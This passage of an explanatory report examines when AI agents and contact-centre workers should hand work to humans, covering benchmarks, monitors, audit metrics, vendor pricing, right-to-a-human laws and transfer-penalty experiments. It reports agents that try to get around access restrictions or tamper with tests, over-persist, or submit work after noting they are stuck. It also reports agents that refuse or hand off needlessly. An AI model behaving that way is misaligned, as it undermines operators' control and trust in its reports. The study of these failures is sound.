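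The researchers also specified what an agent must observe before it has enough evidence to stop. For the locked folder, the agent must have had an edit refused and must also have either seen who owns the folder or tried and failed to change the permissions. A program marked the first step in each run at which all the evidence was present. A handoff counted as premature if it came before that step or before the agent had retried after a temporary fault. If the barrier was persistent, continuing well past that step counted as over-persistence.

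Eight models attempted the tasks both with and without a tool for escalating to a human, for a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. Agents without the tool could still stop honestly by ending the task and declaring their work unverified.

When the agent faced a persistent barrier without the tool, it found sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs. The table covers the 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent found sufficient evidence both with and without the tool.

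| Persistent barriers | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step at which the evidence was sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of the evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The tool changed what agents did after diagnosing the problem, but it didn't help them diagnose it any sooner. The researchers introduced the tool and an instruction to hand off persistent faults at the same time, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

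The unsafe requests were attempts to get around access restrictions or tamper with the tests. All of them came after the agent had sufficient evidence. When the tool was available, 29 runs still contained an unsafe request, and 24 of those were by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Unsafe requests may have fallen partly because the runs were shorter, which left less time for them.

The benefit depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its step budget in 90% of blocked runs without the escalation tool and 26% with it. The two GPT-5.6 models never used up theirs, though with the tool they stopped sooner after finding the evidence. Qwen3-Coder-30B hardly ever used up its budget either, because it usually ended the task and declared the work unverified, which is closer to abstention than to a handoff. It used the escalation tool in only 19.7% of blocked runs, which an operator who counted only exhausted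 budgets would have missed.

### Handing off too soon

The tool also caused some needless handoffs. In one of the temporary faults, the connection to the working environment failed twice and then recovered. Ten of the 816 runs with the tool ended in a handoff with no repair, although another attempt would have worked. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of the ten and Kimi K2.5 for the other.

Terra's repair success on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% (from 143 to 130 repairs in 204 runs). The nine handoffs explain only part of this drop, because five of the thirteen lost repairs involved a different fault, a Git command that failed once. The overall drop also didn't pass the researchers' strict significance test. Across all eight models, repair success after the connection fault fell by only one percentage point, which could be chance.

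Terra handed off in nine of its 102 runs with the connection fault, or about 9%. All nine were among the 15 runs where it first met the fault while using its file editor. In the other 87, a shell command failed first. The researchers didn't assign the first failure at random, so the editor may not be the cause, but a developer could start by looking there. In the 14 comparable runs where Terra or Kimi kept going, the agent always produced a repair, and eight of the repairs passed the tests. The agent tried the editor again in only four of these runs and worked through the shell in the rest, so a rule requiring agents to retry the failed tool would be too narrow.

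Terra over-persisted much less than Haiku or Kimi to begin with, and it made nearly all the premature handoffs. The same tool and instruction can therefore clearly improve one model and have mixed effects on another. The balance of benefit and harm also depends on how often persistent barriers and temporary faults occur. ImpasseBench has 4,344 pairs of runs with persistent barriers and 1,632 with temporary faults, a ratio that the researchers chose. Terra's premature handoffs would matter more in a service where most faults clear by themselves.

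The line between patience and over-persistence is also partly a choice. A lost connection counts as persistent after three failures in a row, because the temporary version recovers after two. After two failures, an agent can't know whether the problem is temporary or persistent. But another attempt takes only one step out of 80, so trying again before calling a human makes sense under almost any realistic trade-off between the two.

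### Reminding a model that ignores the tool

Because Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the software that runs the model. The monitor watched for patterns such as a refused edit, a folder owned by the administrator and a refused permission change. When it found one, it listed the observations for the model, suggested checking what work was still possible and offered a partly completed request for help. The model could ignore all this. If the model escalated, a script removed the barrier and let it continue.

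The researchers tested the monitor on 102 new tasks, each with five persistent barriers in turn, making 510 runs with the monitor and 510 without. With the monitor, escalations rose from 83 runs (16.3%) to 217 (42.5%), and completed repairs rose from 39 (7.6%) to 111 (21.8%). No run succeeded before the script had removed the barrier, so every repair followed an escalation. About half of the escalations led to a repair both with and without the monitor, so the extra handoffs were about as useful as the ones the model made unprompted.

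Most of the gain came from file permissions. When the model couldn't change a source file, escalations rose from 4 to 79 in 102 runs. They didn't rise when the connection failed, because the monitor gave no reminders for connection errors. The researchers had left those reminders out because repeated failures aren't enough to tell whether an outage will last.

On undamaged tasks, the success rate was 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. The researchers had decided beforehand that, to show the monitor does no harm, they needed to rule out a loss of more than three percentage points. Their data couldn't rule out a loss of nearly eleven, so the experiment didn't meet that standard. The monitor never issued a reminder on these tasks, so the difference is most likely due to random variation between runs.

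### Noticing a problem and acting on it

A reminder can only repeat evidence that the agent has already found. ImpasseBench's faults produce plain error messages, and almost every agent found them. Missing information is harder to notice. In tests with removed or muddled facts, Trinh and colleagues measured the share of gaps the agent asked about (recall) and the share of its questions that addressed a real gap (precision). On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, both with a precision of around 55%. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about nearly as many gaps as Claude, but its precision was only 36%.

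An agent that asks about 14% of the gaps may not have noticed the rest, in which case a tool for requesting help won't do much. By contrast, in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway, which a monitor might catch.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found agents that ignored the evidence. Some of its tasks contained a problem that became visible only during the work, such as two contradictory records. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already returned evidence of the problem and the agent carried on. The study counts a refusal or a request for clarification as a correct stop, so it concerns abstention as much as handoffs.

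### What to record in a baseline audit

A baseline audit should include cases that call for different responses. If every test case needs a human, an agent that hands off everything gets a perfect score. The table adapts ImpasseBench's categories to other services.

| Type of case | Right response | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can finish | Finish | Premature handoff |
| A temporary fault | Retry, then finish | Premature handoff |
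| Only outside help can restore progress | Hand off | Over-persistence |
| Part of the work is possible | Do that part and report the rest | Stopping too early, or a false claim of completion |
| The request is impossible or against policy | Explain and refuse | Needless transfer, or a forbidden action |

Customer-service tests need the last row in particular. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) includes "unnecessary escalation" among its failure types, defined partly as transferring a customer when the agent could have completed or refused the request. In its retail example, which resembles the airline transfer described earlier, the agent explained its refusal, but the conversation still ended in a transfer.

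Liu and colleagues use a stricter design. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one version and stop in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores, 59.5% and 59.4%, but their errors differed. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the cases that called for action and stopped correctly in 65.4% of the others. Claude's figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the difference between them shows why an audit should report the two error rates separately even when it uses a combined score. The average across the 17 models also ranged from 28% on tasks with conflicting evidence to 67% on tasks where the agent lacked a necessary tool, so results for one type of case are weak evidence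 about another.

With both rates, an operator can tell whether an agent judges cases badly or merely hands off too readily. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use a method from signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. Applied to handoffs, let H be the share of cases needing a handoff that the agent hands off, and F the share of the other cases that it also hands off. Then

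sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28). Sensitivity measures how well the agent tells the two kinds of case apart. A positive criterion means that it is reluctant to hand off, and a negative one that it is eager.

Suppose one agent hands off 50% of the cases that need it and 10% of the rest, while another hands off 90% and 50%. With equal numbers of both kinds of case, each makes the right choice 70% of the time. Both have a sensitivity of 1.28, but the first has a criterion of 0.64 and the second has a criterion of −0.64. A bonus for handing off might improve the first and would make the second worse. If an agent's sensitivity is close to zero, no bonus or penalty will help much, because it can't tell which cases need a human.

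Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models on whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a room that was either very dry or dangerously humid. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, both the same size, had opposite biases, one towards acting and the other against it, so an operator should repeat the audit whenever the vendor updates the model. In four of the models tested with reversed questions, the apparent bias against acting was mostly a bias towards the word "No". DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had their models answer 0 to act and 1 to escalate, so anyone repeating their test should swap the numbers in some runs to check for a bias towards one number.

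Each test case should run both with and without the handoff option, to show what the option itself changes. It is also useful to run each case with every fact supplied, as Trinh and colleagues did in their tests. If the agent still fails in that run, getting the missing facts from a human would not have been enough.

The number of cases of each type also matters. Terra's nine premature handoffs in 102 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 16%. An agent that makes no errors on 50 cases could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%.

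Neither procedure reproduces the consequences that an agent's decisions have in a real service. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated a cost ratio in a sentence, but the model's errors had no actual consequences. Whether a model follows that sentence might not predict how it would behave under a training reward. In ImpasseBench, handing off carries no penalty and no queue forms. Its faults are also more clear-cut than most real problems. A customer-service agent rarely receives an error message proving that it should stop, so reviewers may disagree about when it had enough evidence to do so.

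Logs of real use have the opposite weakness, because they record when an agent stopped but not when it should have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 12% were requests for missing credentials or access, the closest match to ImpasseBench's barriers. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. To find out when an agent should have stopped, an operator can ask experienced staff to judge a random sample of real cases, including those the agent did not hand off.

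## Choosing which rates a contact centre reports

Judging a sample of cases takes time, so contact centres mostly rely on rates that their software calculates every day. Each rate divides one count by another, and a centre can improve it by changing which cases go into either count. The table gives the usual definitions, though companies differ in the details. A centre wants its transfer rate, average handling time and repeat contact to be low, and the other four rates to be high.

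| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | A cheap way to improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Conversations that end without reaching a human | All conversations in the automated channel | Hide the option to speak to a person |
| Deflection | Contacts that self-service is thought to have prevented | Those contacts plus the ones that reached staff | Take the phone number off the website |
| Resolution | Conversations counted as solved | Conversations the agent took part in | Count silence as success |
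| Transfer rate | Conversations passed to another person or team | All conversations handled | Tell the customer to ring a different number |
| First-contact resolution | Problems solved in one contact | All problems that customers raised | Log a returning customer's problem as a new one |
| Average handling time | Minutes of talking, holding and follow-up work | Calls handled | Transfer the long calls |
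| Repeat contact | Customers who return about the same problem within a set period | All customers served | Shorten the period |

### How the rates go wrong

Three of these rates can improve when customers give up. Suppose a chatbot solves the problems of 600 customers out of 1,000, another 100 give up, and 300 reach staff, who help them all. The company then adds three questions before the option to speak to a person, and 150 of the 300 give up. Containment rises from 70% to 85%, as does a resolution rate that counts silence as success, and the transfer rate falls from 30% to 15%. But the number of customers who get help falls from 900 to 750, and the repeat contact rate will reflect this only if the customers who gave up come back.

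Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a guest article by the software company CallMiner, describes a customer who tried to cancel a subscription that had six months left. The provider's system gave the wrong end date. The chatbot agreed that the date looked wrong but kept repeating how cancellation was supposed to work until the customer demanded a transfer. The article attributes this to a containment target, but this is a guess, and a badly written script could have produced the same loop.

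The article compares containment with average handling time, which contact centres used for decades to judge staff and managers. Workers responded by rushing customers, cutting off complicated calls and avoiding research. Transferring calls lowers the average just as well. A worker who handles eight five-minute calls and two half-hour calls averages 10 minutes per call. If the worker transfers each long call after three minutes, the average drops to 4.6 minutes. A colleague still spends half an hour on each of those calls, so the centre loses the six minutes spent before the transfers.

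Deflection is the hardest rate to check because its numerator is an estimate of what customers would have done otherwise. If 10,000 people read a help page, the company can report 5,000 deflected contacts by assuming that half of them would have phoned, or 1,000 by assuming that one in ten would have. It can't tell from its logs which assumption is right, but it could find out by hiding the page from a random group of visitors and counting their calls.

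First-contact resolution and repeat-contact rates both depend on recognising customers who return. If a company keeps separate records for each channel, a customer who gives up on a chat and phones the next day looks like two new contacts. A short tracking period also misses problems that take time to reappear, such as a wrong charge that the customer next sees on the following month's bill.

Many dissatisfied customers change channels. When the research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers, only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If these customers stop using a chatbot, its containment rate could even rise over time, because those with easy questions remain. But stated willingness is only a rough guide to behaviour. In the same survey, 49% said they would have been open to using a company's chatbot, but only 7% had used one in their latest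 contact.

### A trial that reported several rates together

A centre can make these tricks harder by reporting rates that a single trick would push in different directions. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the better examples. It describes a test of a new AI agent that answered customers' questions about a referral programme at the technology company T-Tech. For eight days, the company randomly assigned conversations to either the new agent or its existing bot, with about 17,500 in each group.

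| Measure | Existing bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Operator time per user | Baseline | 30.4% lower |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed interactions with any consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

In a separate review, experts found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments handled by the new agent, below the company's limit of 5%.

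The researchers call the first measure automation, but it is a containment rate, and they point out that a conversation can close without the problem being solved. Customers giving up could therefore explain the rise of 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 18.8). An easier week or a change in the mix of customers can't explain it, because the company assigned conversations at random, and the confidence interval is too far above zero for chance to explain it.

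The fall in operator time shows that the extra closures saved work, which wasn't guaranteed. In the trial of a conversational assistant described earlier, escalations fell sharply, but the rate at which users reached a human barely changed.

Average handling time can also be misleading. The share of conversations that reached an operator fell by 48%, from 36.7% to 19.2%, while operator time fell by only 30.4%. If customers in both groups had about the same number of conversations, each remaining handoff took about a third longer, most likely because the new agent had taken over many of the easy cases. A manager who looked only at average handling time would have thought that the operators were getting slower.

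The fall in repeat contact makes it unlikely that the extra closures were mostly customers who gave up and came straight back, but customers may still have given up for good or returned after 48 hours. The two rates also don't show exactly how many conversations ended well. If both cover all conversations, between 51.9% and 71.1% of the new agent's conversations closed without an operator and without a return within 48 hours. The lower figure assumes that every returning customer came from a conversation closed without an operator, and the higher one assumes that as many as possible came from conversations with an operator.

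For the existing bot, the range is 29.2% to 63.3%. The ranges overlap, so in theory the new agent could have done worse on this measure, but only if very different customers returned in the two groups. A centre can remove the doubt by reporting repeat contact separately for kept and handed-off cases.

The expert reviews separately checked whether the agent closed conversations by giving confident wrong answers. A customer who is told the wrong date for a bonus won't complain until that date has passed, which may be more than 48 hours later. The agent's critical error rate was 0.7%, and the whole confidence interval, from 0.3% to 1.6%, is comfortably below the company's limit. That rate covers only the new agent, so the fairer comparison with the existing bot is the rate of errors of all kinds, which fell from 25.9% to 9.3%.

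An earlier nine-day trial with 19,118 customers shows how the additional measures can change a decision. The company compared several versions of the agent, which differed mainly in their training. One version, trained to imitate a stronger model, closed 82.2% of conversations, close to the 84.4% for the version the company eventually chose. But experts found critical errors in 3.1% of the imitation-trained version's reviewed conversations, compared with 0.9% for the chosen version.

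Another version, which learned partly from templates of operators' replies, closed 78.6% of conversations but reduced operator time by only 11.0%, compared with 28.6% for the chosen version. In earlier tests on recorded conversations, an AI judge had preferred its replies to the chosen version's in 74.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. If T-Tech had relied on the judge, it would have picked the version that saved less operator time.

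None of these figures comes from asking customers whether their problem was solved. The agent could only look up information, so the results may not carry over to one that issues refunds or changes bookings. The company monitored the system for about five weeks after the test, which is too short to show how it handles new products or rules. Even so, the figures from Stoianov and colleagues give an operator much more to judge an agent by than a containment rate does.

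### Contracts that charge per resolution

A vendor's contract can base its price on one of these rates. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 for most kinds of "outcome" that its AI agent, Fin, achieves in a chat or an email. Under the terms set out in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution counts as an outcome if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help after Fin's last answer. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution".

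The table lists the main terms and the behaviour each rewards. The vendor's financial incentives aren't evidence that Intercom designs Fin to exploit them.

| What happens | Charge | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The customer leaves silently after an answer | $0.99 | Answering even when the answer may not help |
| The customer leaves silently after a clarifying question | None | Answering instead of asking |
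| The customer asks for a person or shows frustration, and Fin escalates | None | Discouraging requests for a person |
| Fin hands off as part of a procedure that the operator has set up | $0.99 | Handing off through procedures |
| Fin passes on a sales lead that meets the operator's criteria | $9.99 | Passing on doubtful leads |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Refund | Solving the problem the first time |

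Suppose Fin has a doubtful answer to a question, and 60% of customers who receive such an answer leave without asking for more help. Answering earns Intercom 59 cents on average, while an ordinary escalation earns nothing, so Intercom makes more money if Fin answers, however unlikely the answer is to be right. For the operator, answering makes sense only when the chance that the answer is right is above the handoff threshold.

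Other parts of the terms reduce this conflict. By default, Fin escalates when a customer shows frustration, although Intercom earns nothing when it does. The refund also makes some bad answers unprofitable, but Intercom promises it only when the customer returns to the same conversation. The operator may still pay $0.99 for a customer who gives up and phones instead. Sher confirms that Intercom charges for a frustrated customer who just leaves, and suggests that operators set up rules to escalate sooner.

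The charge for a handoff can depend on where the operator writes the instruction. If an operator tells Fin to pass refund disputes to a person, each completed handoff costs $0.99 when the instruction is in a procedure and nothing when it is in the general escalation rules. An operator should check where each team's handoff instructions are written before comparing the teams' bills or outcome counts.

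The terms also contain an exception to their promise that an operator will never pay when a customer explicitly asks for a human. If the operator has set Fin to collect information before the transfer, and the customer asks for a person and then stops replying, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. An operator with this setting could pay for customers who gave up while trying to reach a person, and would count them as successes.

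Intercom's other products follow different rules, so the same customer behaviour can produce different resolution counts in different channels. Under Fin's terms for companies that use another vendor's helpdesk software, a conversation counts as unresolved if the customer has asked for a person. If the customer doesn't respond within 24 hours of Fin's last reply, the conversation counts as an assumed resolution. For phone calls, Intercom doesn't charge when the caller asks for a person or hangs up during a transfer.

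Zendesk, a competitor, also has a language model check conversations. According to *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, Zendesk charges for its advanced agents' work only if the model concludes that the customer's request was satisfactorily resolved. A conversation that reaches a human no longer counts. For messaging, the check runs two hours after the first message by default, and the operator can extend this to 72 hours. A model that reads a conversation after two hours can tell whether the agent promised a refund, but it can't confirm that the customer received it.

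With one type of automatic email reply, Zendesk's software detects the language, intent or mood of a message and sends a standard response. Zendesk counts a resolution if neither the customer nor a member of staff answers within 72 hours. A customer still waiting for a human after three days therefore counts as an automated success, and the operator pays for more resolutions when staff are slower to reply.

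Intercom used to charge for its AI agent, Fin, only when it resolved a case, so the company earned nothing when Fin did most of the work and then handed the case to a human as planned. It now charges for "outcomes", which include planned handoffs. Intercom said this lets operators design workflows that include a human when necessary, for example to comply with regulations. The company no longer loses revenue on useful handoffs, but it now earns as much from a planned handoff as from a resolution. Fin's published resolution rate still excludes handoffs, so a customer can be billed for more outcomes than there were resolutions.

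Zendesk has moved towards a stricter definition of a resolution. TechRadar reported that in 2026 the company announced it would charge only for resolutions confirmed by a dedicated AI evaluation model, which excludes low-value exchanges. Zendesk calls this verification independent, but it both supplies the model and collects the fee. An operator can check the model's decisions by having its own staff review a random sample of billed conversations and by contacting some of the customers.

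CallMiner's article proposes charging for usage instead, so that the vendor loses nothing when a conversation reaches a human. The operator would then pay for every minute a chatbot spends without making progress, and would have a reason to fix the chatbot. But the vendor would earn more from long conversations than from short ones. Usage pricing suits an operator that watches its costs closely but may be worse for one that doesn't.

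### A legal right to reach a person

Several governments have begun to restrict how far companies can go to keep customers in automated channels. Spain's Law 10/2025, published in the state gazette (BOE, 2025), has the most detailed requirements. It covers basic services such as energy, water and transport, as well as large companies in other sectors. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. The law bans companies from offering only automated customer service, and customers who make contact by phone or electronically can ask for a person at any point, starting from the main menu.

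The law took effect on December 28, 2025, and companies have until December 28, 2026, to adapt, according to KPMG (2026). *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) confirmed in October that the deadline still stood.

Spain has also closed one of the loopholes described earlier. A company can't count a call as answered unless the caller was able to explain the problem and ask for an operator, so a menu that doesn't allow this no longer improves the answer rate. The company also can't cut off a caller because the wait has grown too long, and in a dispute it has to prove that it complied.

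The time limit is less clear. Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person in less than three minutes "on average". This could mean that 95% of customers must each wait less than three minutes, or that the average wait among 95% of them must be less than three minutes. Under the second reading, a company with 100 requests could answer 50 at once, leave 45 customers waiting six minutes each and ignore the other five, because the average for the 95 would be about 2.8 minutes. An operator should report the share of all requests answered within three minutes, which is harder to manipulate.

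California has a looser rule. Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that Assembly Bill 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request, or else schedule an appointment. They must also disclose when a customer-service representative is a chatbot. The requirements begin on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

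The appointment option could distort waiting times in the same way as the Social Security Administration's callbacks, which the agency counted as zero-minute waits. If a customer asks for a person on Monday and gets an appointment on Wednesday, the company may have followed the law, but it should include the two-day wait in its average.

*NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reported in October that New York City had proposed its own rule, which would require businesses to disclose automated systems and let customers speak to a person. Those systems would also have to avoid repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their questions, so the loop in CallMiner's example could violate the rule even if the customer never asked for a transfer.

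A federal bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would let customers who reach an AI system or a worker abroad ask for a person located in the United States. Businesses would also have to certify their compliance to the Federal Trade Commission each year, according to the National Law Review. Senators introduced the bill in July 2025 and sent it to a committee, the last action that GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) lists. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

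A containment target can conflict with a customer's right to speak to a person. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 customers ask for a human, and managers have set a containment target of 85%. To meet it, the contact centre can let at most 150 conversations reach staff, so at least 50 of the people who asked must not get through. Some might accept the chatbot's help after all, but the centre also has a reason to talk them out of speaking to a human or make them wait until they leave.

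The operator should therefore take explicit requests for a person out of the containment rate and report separately how many customers asked for one, how many of them reached one, and how long they waited. Containment among the remaining customers still gives managers a rough idea of how much work the chatbot takes on, provided they read it alongside repeat contact and reviewed errors. The share of customers who ask for a person is also useful because it should fall when the chatbot gets better at solving problems, but it makes a poor target because hiding the option also lowers it.

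Companies reasonably object to these laws because a customer may ask for a person even when the chatbot could have solved the problem in a minute, using staff time that another customer needs more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the bill, acknowledges that chatbots handle many routine questions quickly, cheaply and around the clock. The law lets the customer decide on the handoff without paying for the staff time, while the operator bears most of the cost of the handoff, c in the earlier formula.

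A centre that must answer nearly everyone within three minutes also needs enough staff for its busiest periods, and some of them will have little to do the rest of the time. The IRS had this problem with its high phone targets. California's 15-minute limit and appointment option give companies more room to spread out the work.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. In an April letter, CalChamber (2026) warned that time limits would rush staff, cause mistakes and put customers' data at risk. The signed law limits how long a customer waits to reach a person, not how long the conversation lasts, so it doesn't directly require staff to hurry. But a manager with a long queue may still press staff to finish calls sooner, which would improve average handling time while making the service worse. In June, CalChamber added that compliance costs could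 raise prices and lower the quality of service.

The cost of giving customers a right to speak to a person depends largely on how many use it. T-Tech's operators spent 30% less time per user after the company introduced a better agent, and repeat contact fell. At least for routine questions, a company may be able to afford prompt human help for everyone who asks, because fewer people need to ask when the agent is good.

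## Setting bonuses and penalties for human staff

Tying pay to the transfer rate gives contact-centre workers a financial reason to change when they transfer customers. Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2023), in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, studied how people respond to such incentives. They began with the case of a mid-sized US bank that had redesigned its bonuses, then built a model of the transfer decision and tested it in online experiments.

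### The bank's scorecard

The bank's call centre served about 3 million consumers and small-business owners. In late 2017, its managers looked at calls from customers who couldn't get into online banking and found that individual workers transferred between 3.8% and 36.9% of those calls. The managers thought this range was too wide. In April 2018, they introduced a scorecard that affected each worker's bonus and shifts.

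ICMI's *Tackling Transferred Calls Through Your Agent Scorecard* gives a formula for the productivity part of the scorecard. Each call starts at 80 points. The worker gains up to 20 points for resolving or transferring the call in less than 85% of the average handling time, and loses 20 for any transfer. The monthly score is the average over all calls.

| | Before the 85% mark | After the 85% mark |
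|---|---|---|
| Worker resolves the call | Up to 100 | 80 |
| Worker transfers the call | Up to 80 | 60 |

The managers wanted workers to keep short calls and pass on long ones quickly. The formula encourages the first more effectively than the second. A worker who recognises a long call early scores at most 80 for transferring it and would score 80 for finishing it. After the 85% mark, a transfer loses 20 points while another half hour on the phone loses none, so this part of the scorecard encourages workers to stay on calls too long. Other parts, which mostly concerned customer satisfaction, may have offset this.

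The median transfer rate for these calls fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. Between the twelve months before and the twelve months after, it fell from 13.9% to 9.8%. But rates above the 85th percentile didn't show the same drop, so the scorecard had less effect on the workers with the highest transfer rates.

The ICMI article calls the scorecard "pretty effective", but its evidence is a before-and-after comparison of transfer rates, which can't show whether customers got better service. The journal paper is more cautious and suggests that transfers may have fallen too far.

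### When a calculating worker transfers

In the simplest version of the model, a worker makes a first attempt at each request, which takes time T₁ and succeeds with probability p₁. If it fails, the worker can transfer the request or make a second attempt, which takes time T₂ and always succeeds. A resolved request earns r points and a transfer loses d points. (The penalty d falls on the worker and may differ from c, the operator's real cost of a handoff.) If there is always another customer waiting, the worker's earnings per unit of time are

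[p₁r − (1 − p₁)d] / T₁ for always transferring after a failed first attempt, and

r / [T₁ + (1 − p₁)T₂] for always making the second attempt.

Each formula divides the average points per request by the average time per request. In the experiments, r was 100, T₁ was 10 and p₁ was one half. Without a penalty, always transferring earns 5 points per unit of time. If second attempts take 30 units, always continuing earns 4, so always transferring earns 25% more, a percentage the researchers call the transfer return. A 10-point penalty lowers what always transferring earns to 4.5 points per unit of time and the transfer return to 12.5%.

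With only the bonus, a calculating worker transfers whenever the second attempt would take more than 20 units, because the expert's time doesn't count against the worker. The 10-point penalty raises this limit to about 24 units.

### What people did

Hathaway and colleagues recruited 322 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play call-centre workers. They excluded 49 who did badly on comprehension checks, leaving 273. Each participant played two paid rounds of 200 time units, with the same second-attempt time and penalty in both. Participants earned 10 cents for each resolved request and lost one cent for each penalised transfer. They earned about $4 on average for 15 minutes, including a participation fee.

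| Time for second attempt | Penalty | Participants | Transfer return | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 43 | 25% | 68% |
| 25 | None | 41 | 12.5% | 65% |
| 15 | None | 40 | −12.5% | 36% |
| 35 | 10 points | 38 | 23.8% | 66% |
| 30 | 10 points | 34 | 12.5% | 55% |
| 20 | 10 points | 34 | −10% | 29% |
| 15 | 10 points | 43 | −21.3% | 26% |

Someone who calculated perfectly would transfer every unresolved request when the return is positive and none when it is negative. Real people were much less consistent, but as predicted, they transferred more requests when second attempts took longer and fewer when there was a penalty.

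The penalty also reduced transfers by more than its monetary value would explain. In the two conditions with a return of 12.5%, people transferred 65% of unresolved requests without a penalty and 55% with one. Using all seven conditions, the researchers estimated that a penalty lowered the transfer rate by 14.4 percentage points when both choices paid the same.

The regression also gives a rough estimate of how large the penalty seemed to participants. When second attempts took 30 units, the 10-point penalty had about the effect that a 20-point penalty should have had. The margin of error is wide, from just over 10 points to almost 30.

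### A penalty that is right on paper

Suppose each transfer takes expert time that costs an operator the equivalent of 10 points, and the operator charges workers exactly that so that their earnings reflect its costs. This is the right penalty for a calculating worker. It changes the decision only for requests whose second attempt would take between 20 and 24 units. Without the penalty, the worker would transfer these requests, even though the operator would be better off if the worker kept them.

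Requests with a 30-unit second attempt should still go to the expert, since transferring them earns 4.5 points per unit of time and keeping them earns 4. A worker who maximised points per unit of time would transfer them all, with or without the penalty. The participants transferred 68% without it and 55% with it, so the penalty leaves 13 more requests per 100 with the wrong person. The lower return explains about three of these, judging by the 65% transfer rate in the unpenalised condition with the same return. The other ten are an overreaction to the penalty.

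In this example, the overreaction from a 65% transfer rate to 55% reduces points per unit of time by only about 1%, because the two choices yield similar amounts. People overreacted less when the better choice was more obvious. With a return of about 25%, the transfer rates with and without a penalty differed by only two percentage points.

But the experiment guaranteed that a second attempt would succeed, so a worker who kept a request too long wasted only time. In a real call centre, the worker may never solve the problem or may give the customer a wrong answer, so the same overreaction could do much more harm.

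The penalty didn't make people worse at the task overall. They chose the better option 65.6% of the time without it and 67.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The penalty mainly changed the kind of mistake they made, from transferring requests needlessly to keeping requests they should have passed on. If the front line can handle nearly everything, an operator may even benefit from this bias.

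### Why people overreact

The researchers considered three explanations for the overreaction to the penalty. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, was weakly associated with fewer transfers under the penalty, but the overreaction remained after they controlled for it. Short-sightedness didn't explain it either, since models in which people gave less weight to later earnings fitted the data slightly worse.

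The researchers favour the third explanation, that a penalty makes the calculation harder and people fall back on a simple rule of avoiding transfers. This would explain why the overreaction shrank when the right answer was more obvious. The overreaction also seemed stronger among people who had struggled with the comprehension questions. But the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and they call for a closer study of the causes.

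People did not have this trouble with queues. In a second experiment, with 121 participants and no penalty, the queue was empty half the time. When it was empty, a worker who finished a request had to wait 10 units for the next one, which made transferring less attractive. When a second attempt took 30 units, the best policy was to transfer only if another customer was waiting. Participants transferred 65% of requests when someone was waiting and 40% when the queue was empty.

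With a 45-unit second attempt, when they should always have transferred, the transfer rates were 72% and 68%. The rates were 34% and 11% with a 15-unit second attempt, when they should never have transferred. After accounting for the transfer return, the researchers detected no further effect of the state of the queue. They could have missed a small bias, but probably not one as large as the overreaction to the penalty.

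The researchers suggest that managers could make the queue more visible to workers. But the experiment covered only the front-line worker's queue, and the change could backfire if the experts are the bottleneck. *Gatekeepers at Work*, a study of a maternity hospital, found that midwives with more patients referred more of the complex cases to specialists. This helped the midwives cope but gave the specialists more work.

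### When only the worker knows the case

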